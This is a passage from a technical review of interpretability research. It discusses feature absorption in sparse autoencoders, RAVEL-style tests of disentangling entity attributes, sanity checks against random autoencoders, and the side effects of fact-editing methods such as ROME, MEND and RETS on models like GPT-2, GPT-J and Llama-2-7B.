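Feature absorption is a more serious distortion. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains it with pigs and mammals. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can activate fewer latents by learning one for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs.

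The same could happen with relations. Suppose a model has a feature for companies and another, at right angles to it, for questions about chief executives. Every company_ceo prompt activates both with strength 1. Two separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single latent halfway between the two directions would incur only √2 ≈ 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn one latent for "chief executive of a company" and another for "company, but not its chief executive". The relations company_ceo and company_hq would then appear to have separate features, even though the model uses the same company feature for both. So finding two latents behind one neuron doesn't prove that the neuron is polysemantic.

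### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

One way to test a set of features is to change one fact about an entity and check whether the other facts stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark for this with five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. These attributes are relations in the sense used here.

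Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain feature carries a city's continent. The model first reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the feature's value. The model then reads "Paris is in the continent of", but with Tokyo's value inserted at "Paris". It should now answer "Asia". With the same value inserted, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Huang and colleagues calculate

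Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

Cause is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes to the other entity's. Iso is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes where the answer stays correct. If the model initially answers every prompt correctly, an intervention that does nothing has an Iso of 100% and a Cause near zero, so it scores about 50%.

They compared several methods on Llama-2-7B:

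| What the researchers swapped | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All values in the layer | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A selected set of neurons | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Directions found by rotation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The autoencoder did no better than leaving the model unchanged. But the comparison is uneven, because the methods in the last two rows learned from examples of the desired answers, while the autoencoder learned its latents without them. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream, so the most similar of Liu and colleagues' neurons are the down_proj ones.

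None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. The model may use a city's country to work out its language. If so, no choice of features will let us change one without the other.

Huang and colleagues made their swaps at the last token of the entity's name, which in prompts like these comes before the words that specify the attribute. Their benchmark therefore tests whether the model represents different facts about Paris separately. Relation neurons are supposed to represent which attribute is requested, and the model could separate the facts without separating the requests, or the reverse.

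### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

To make the comparison fairer, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, selected both the best neurons and the best latents using examples of the desired answers. The "neurons" are again coordinates of the residual stream. They tested four existing autoencoders on 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. Their upper reference was distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the coordinate system specifically for this task.

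The table gives the average of two accuracies in per cent, one for the attribute they wanted to change and one for the attribute they wanted to keep:

| Features | Changing country, layer 1 | Changing continent, layer 1 | Changing country, layer 5 | Changing continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
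| Apollo autoencoder (e2e) | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo autoencoder (e2e+ds) | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |
| Learned rotation | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |

Only the OpenAI autoencoder, a TopK design, did about as well as the neurons, and even the neurons may have barely separated country from continent. To change the country in layer 1, the selection procedure swapped 89% of the neurons. This changed the country in 96% of cases but left the continent correct in only 46%. To change the continent, it swapped 12% of the neurons, and the continent changed as intended in 48% of cases. Swapping nearly all or nearly none of the neurons would produce a similar pattern, because the continent is correct regardless of the swap whenever both cities are on the same continent.

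The rotation shows that the two attributes can be separated in this model. But it separated only one pair, so we can't infer from it whether the layer holds more features than dimensions. Features at an angle to the neurons would explain the mixing of this pair as well as superposition would.

Part of the autoencoders' failure came from reconstruction error rather than mixed features. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the values in layer 1 with an autoencoder's reconstruction and changed nothing else, GPT-2 kept 95% of its knowledge of the cities with the OpenAI autoencoder but 1% or less with one of the Apollo ones. Researchers can avoid this damage when removing a single latent by subtracting only its contribution from the original values.

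### Newer autoencoders and random ones

Autoencoders have improved since then. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 of them in seven designs and ran the RAVEL test on them, again using examples to select the latents. The Matryoshka design, which nests small sets of latents inside larger ones, did best. Each set must rebuild the activations on its own, which preserves general latents that absorption would otherwise break up.

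RAVEL scores were highest with more than 400 latents active at once, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit forces several concepts into one latent. Settings that keep the list of latents short and readable therefore separate attributes less well.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 70.6% on this test for a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The standard deviation was 0.1 points over five runs with different random seeds. The score isn't comparable with the 48.6% for Llama-2-7B, because the model and the method of selecting latents were both different. A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and nobody can check this one against the true features of a language model.

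Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a strong reason for doubt. They trained autoencoders while holding some of their parts at or near random starting values, and compared these with normally trained ones. The results below are for one design on Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | About 72% to 74% |
| Directions kept close to their random start | Up to 78% |
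| Directions fixed at random | 57% to 62% |
| Input weights fixed at random | 63% |

The second row is less damaging than it looks, because a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as "close" to its starting point. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These latents could therefore capture a good deal of information about the model's features.

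The fully random directions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse. Still, they beat the 50% expected from doing nothing, by roughly a third to a half of the trained autoencoder's margin. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the selection procedure can apparently find some that happen to affect one attribute more than the others. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that its latents are features of the model.

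Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most frequent features. This is a problem for research on versatility, because superposition should make rarer features share neurons more, and autoencoders are most likely to miss those features.

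Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder with a different random seed. The number of latents that use a given neuron could therefore change between training runs.

### Testing relation neurons directly

None of these studies examined the relation neurons that Liu and colleagues identified. One could do so by training an autoencoder on the hidden values of a middle layer of Llama-2-7B and looking for latents that respond to star_constellation or landmark_continent and have a large weight on a neuron on both relations' lists.

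Finding a separate latent for each relation would fit superposition, while a single latent that responds to both would fit a common concept such as location. Because absorption can split a common concept into two latents, the prompts should also include other questions about locations. Removing each latent in turn would then show whether accuracy falls on one relation or both. The same steps should be repeated on an autoencoder with random directions, since it could seem to separate the relations by chance.

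The same test with a transcoder would show whether the layer also computes the two relations' updates separately. Korznikov and colleagues did not include transcoders in their comparison, so it is not known how much better trained transcoders would do than random ones.

### Side effects of removing or editing facts

If relations share neurons, it is hard to remove only one kind of fact by switching off its neurons. Suppose a developer wants to stop Llama-2-7B from revealing people's occupations and switches off the neurons on the person_occupation list. This also switches off a tenth of the neurons on the person_sport_position list. The size of the overlap is a poor predictor of the damage to other relations, so the developer would have to test those relations too.

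Editing a single fact can also change a model's answers about other facts. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using ROME, a common editing method. After ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also gives answers connected with Britain when asked about his wife and other matters. The paper calls this over-generalising.

To measure it, they asked the edited model about other relations of the same subject and checked whether it still preferred the original answer to the newly inserted one. They also asked about the edited relation for other subjects. These are their results for GPT-J, in per cent:

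| Editing method | New fact preferred | Other relations of the subject intact | Same relation intact for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.7 | 100.0 | 83.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 48.5 | 79.4 |
| PMET | 99.9 | 55.6 | 79.6 |
| MEND | 96.8 | 99.2 | 53.8 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| RETS without subject constraint | 100.0 | 90.7 | 23.7 |

When ROME edited one of a subject's relations in Llama-2-7B, it left the others intact in only 53.6% of cases. *Relation Also Knows* offers a simpler explanation than shared neurons. ROME changes the weights of a feed-forward layer so that the model produces a new output at the last token of the subject. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", that token comes before "citizen", so the altered output at "Reus" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about his citizenship or his wife. The edit would therefore affect other relations even if every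 relation had its own neurons.

The paper's method, RETS, supports this explanation. It edits the model at the last token of the prompt and in a later layer, where the model has already processed the relation. In Llama-2-7B, this left other relations intact in 83.1% of cases. But editing there also affects other subjects, because the model's internal values at that token are similar across subjects in prompts about citizenship. RETS includes a constraint to keep subjects separate, and without it the same relation stayed intact for other subjects only 23.7% of the time in GPT-J. Neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject would produce this effect.

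MEND, which trains additional networks to calculate the change in weights, barely changed the subject's other relations in GPT-J. Editing one relation can therefore leave the others largely intact, although MEND damaged other subjects more than ROME did.

Some side effects of an edit may be correct. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the model should arguably also place Paris in Asia, and a test that counts this change as damage would penalise the model for being consistent. Other side effects may come from general damage to the model, especially when the edit affects thousands of neurons.

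To find out how much shared neurons contribute to an edit's side effects, one could run the edit twice more. The first run would hold fixed the weights of neurons on both relations' lists, and the second would hold fixed the weights of equally many neurons on only the edited relation's list. If the side effects shrink no more in the first run than in the second, they must have another cause.
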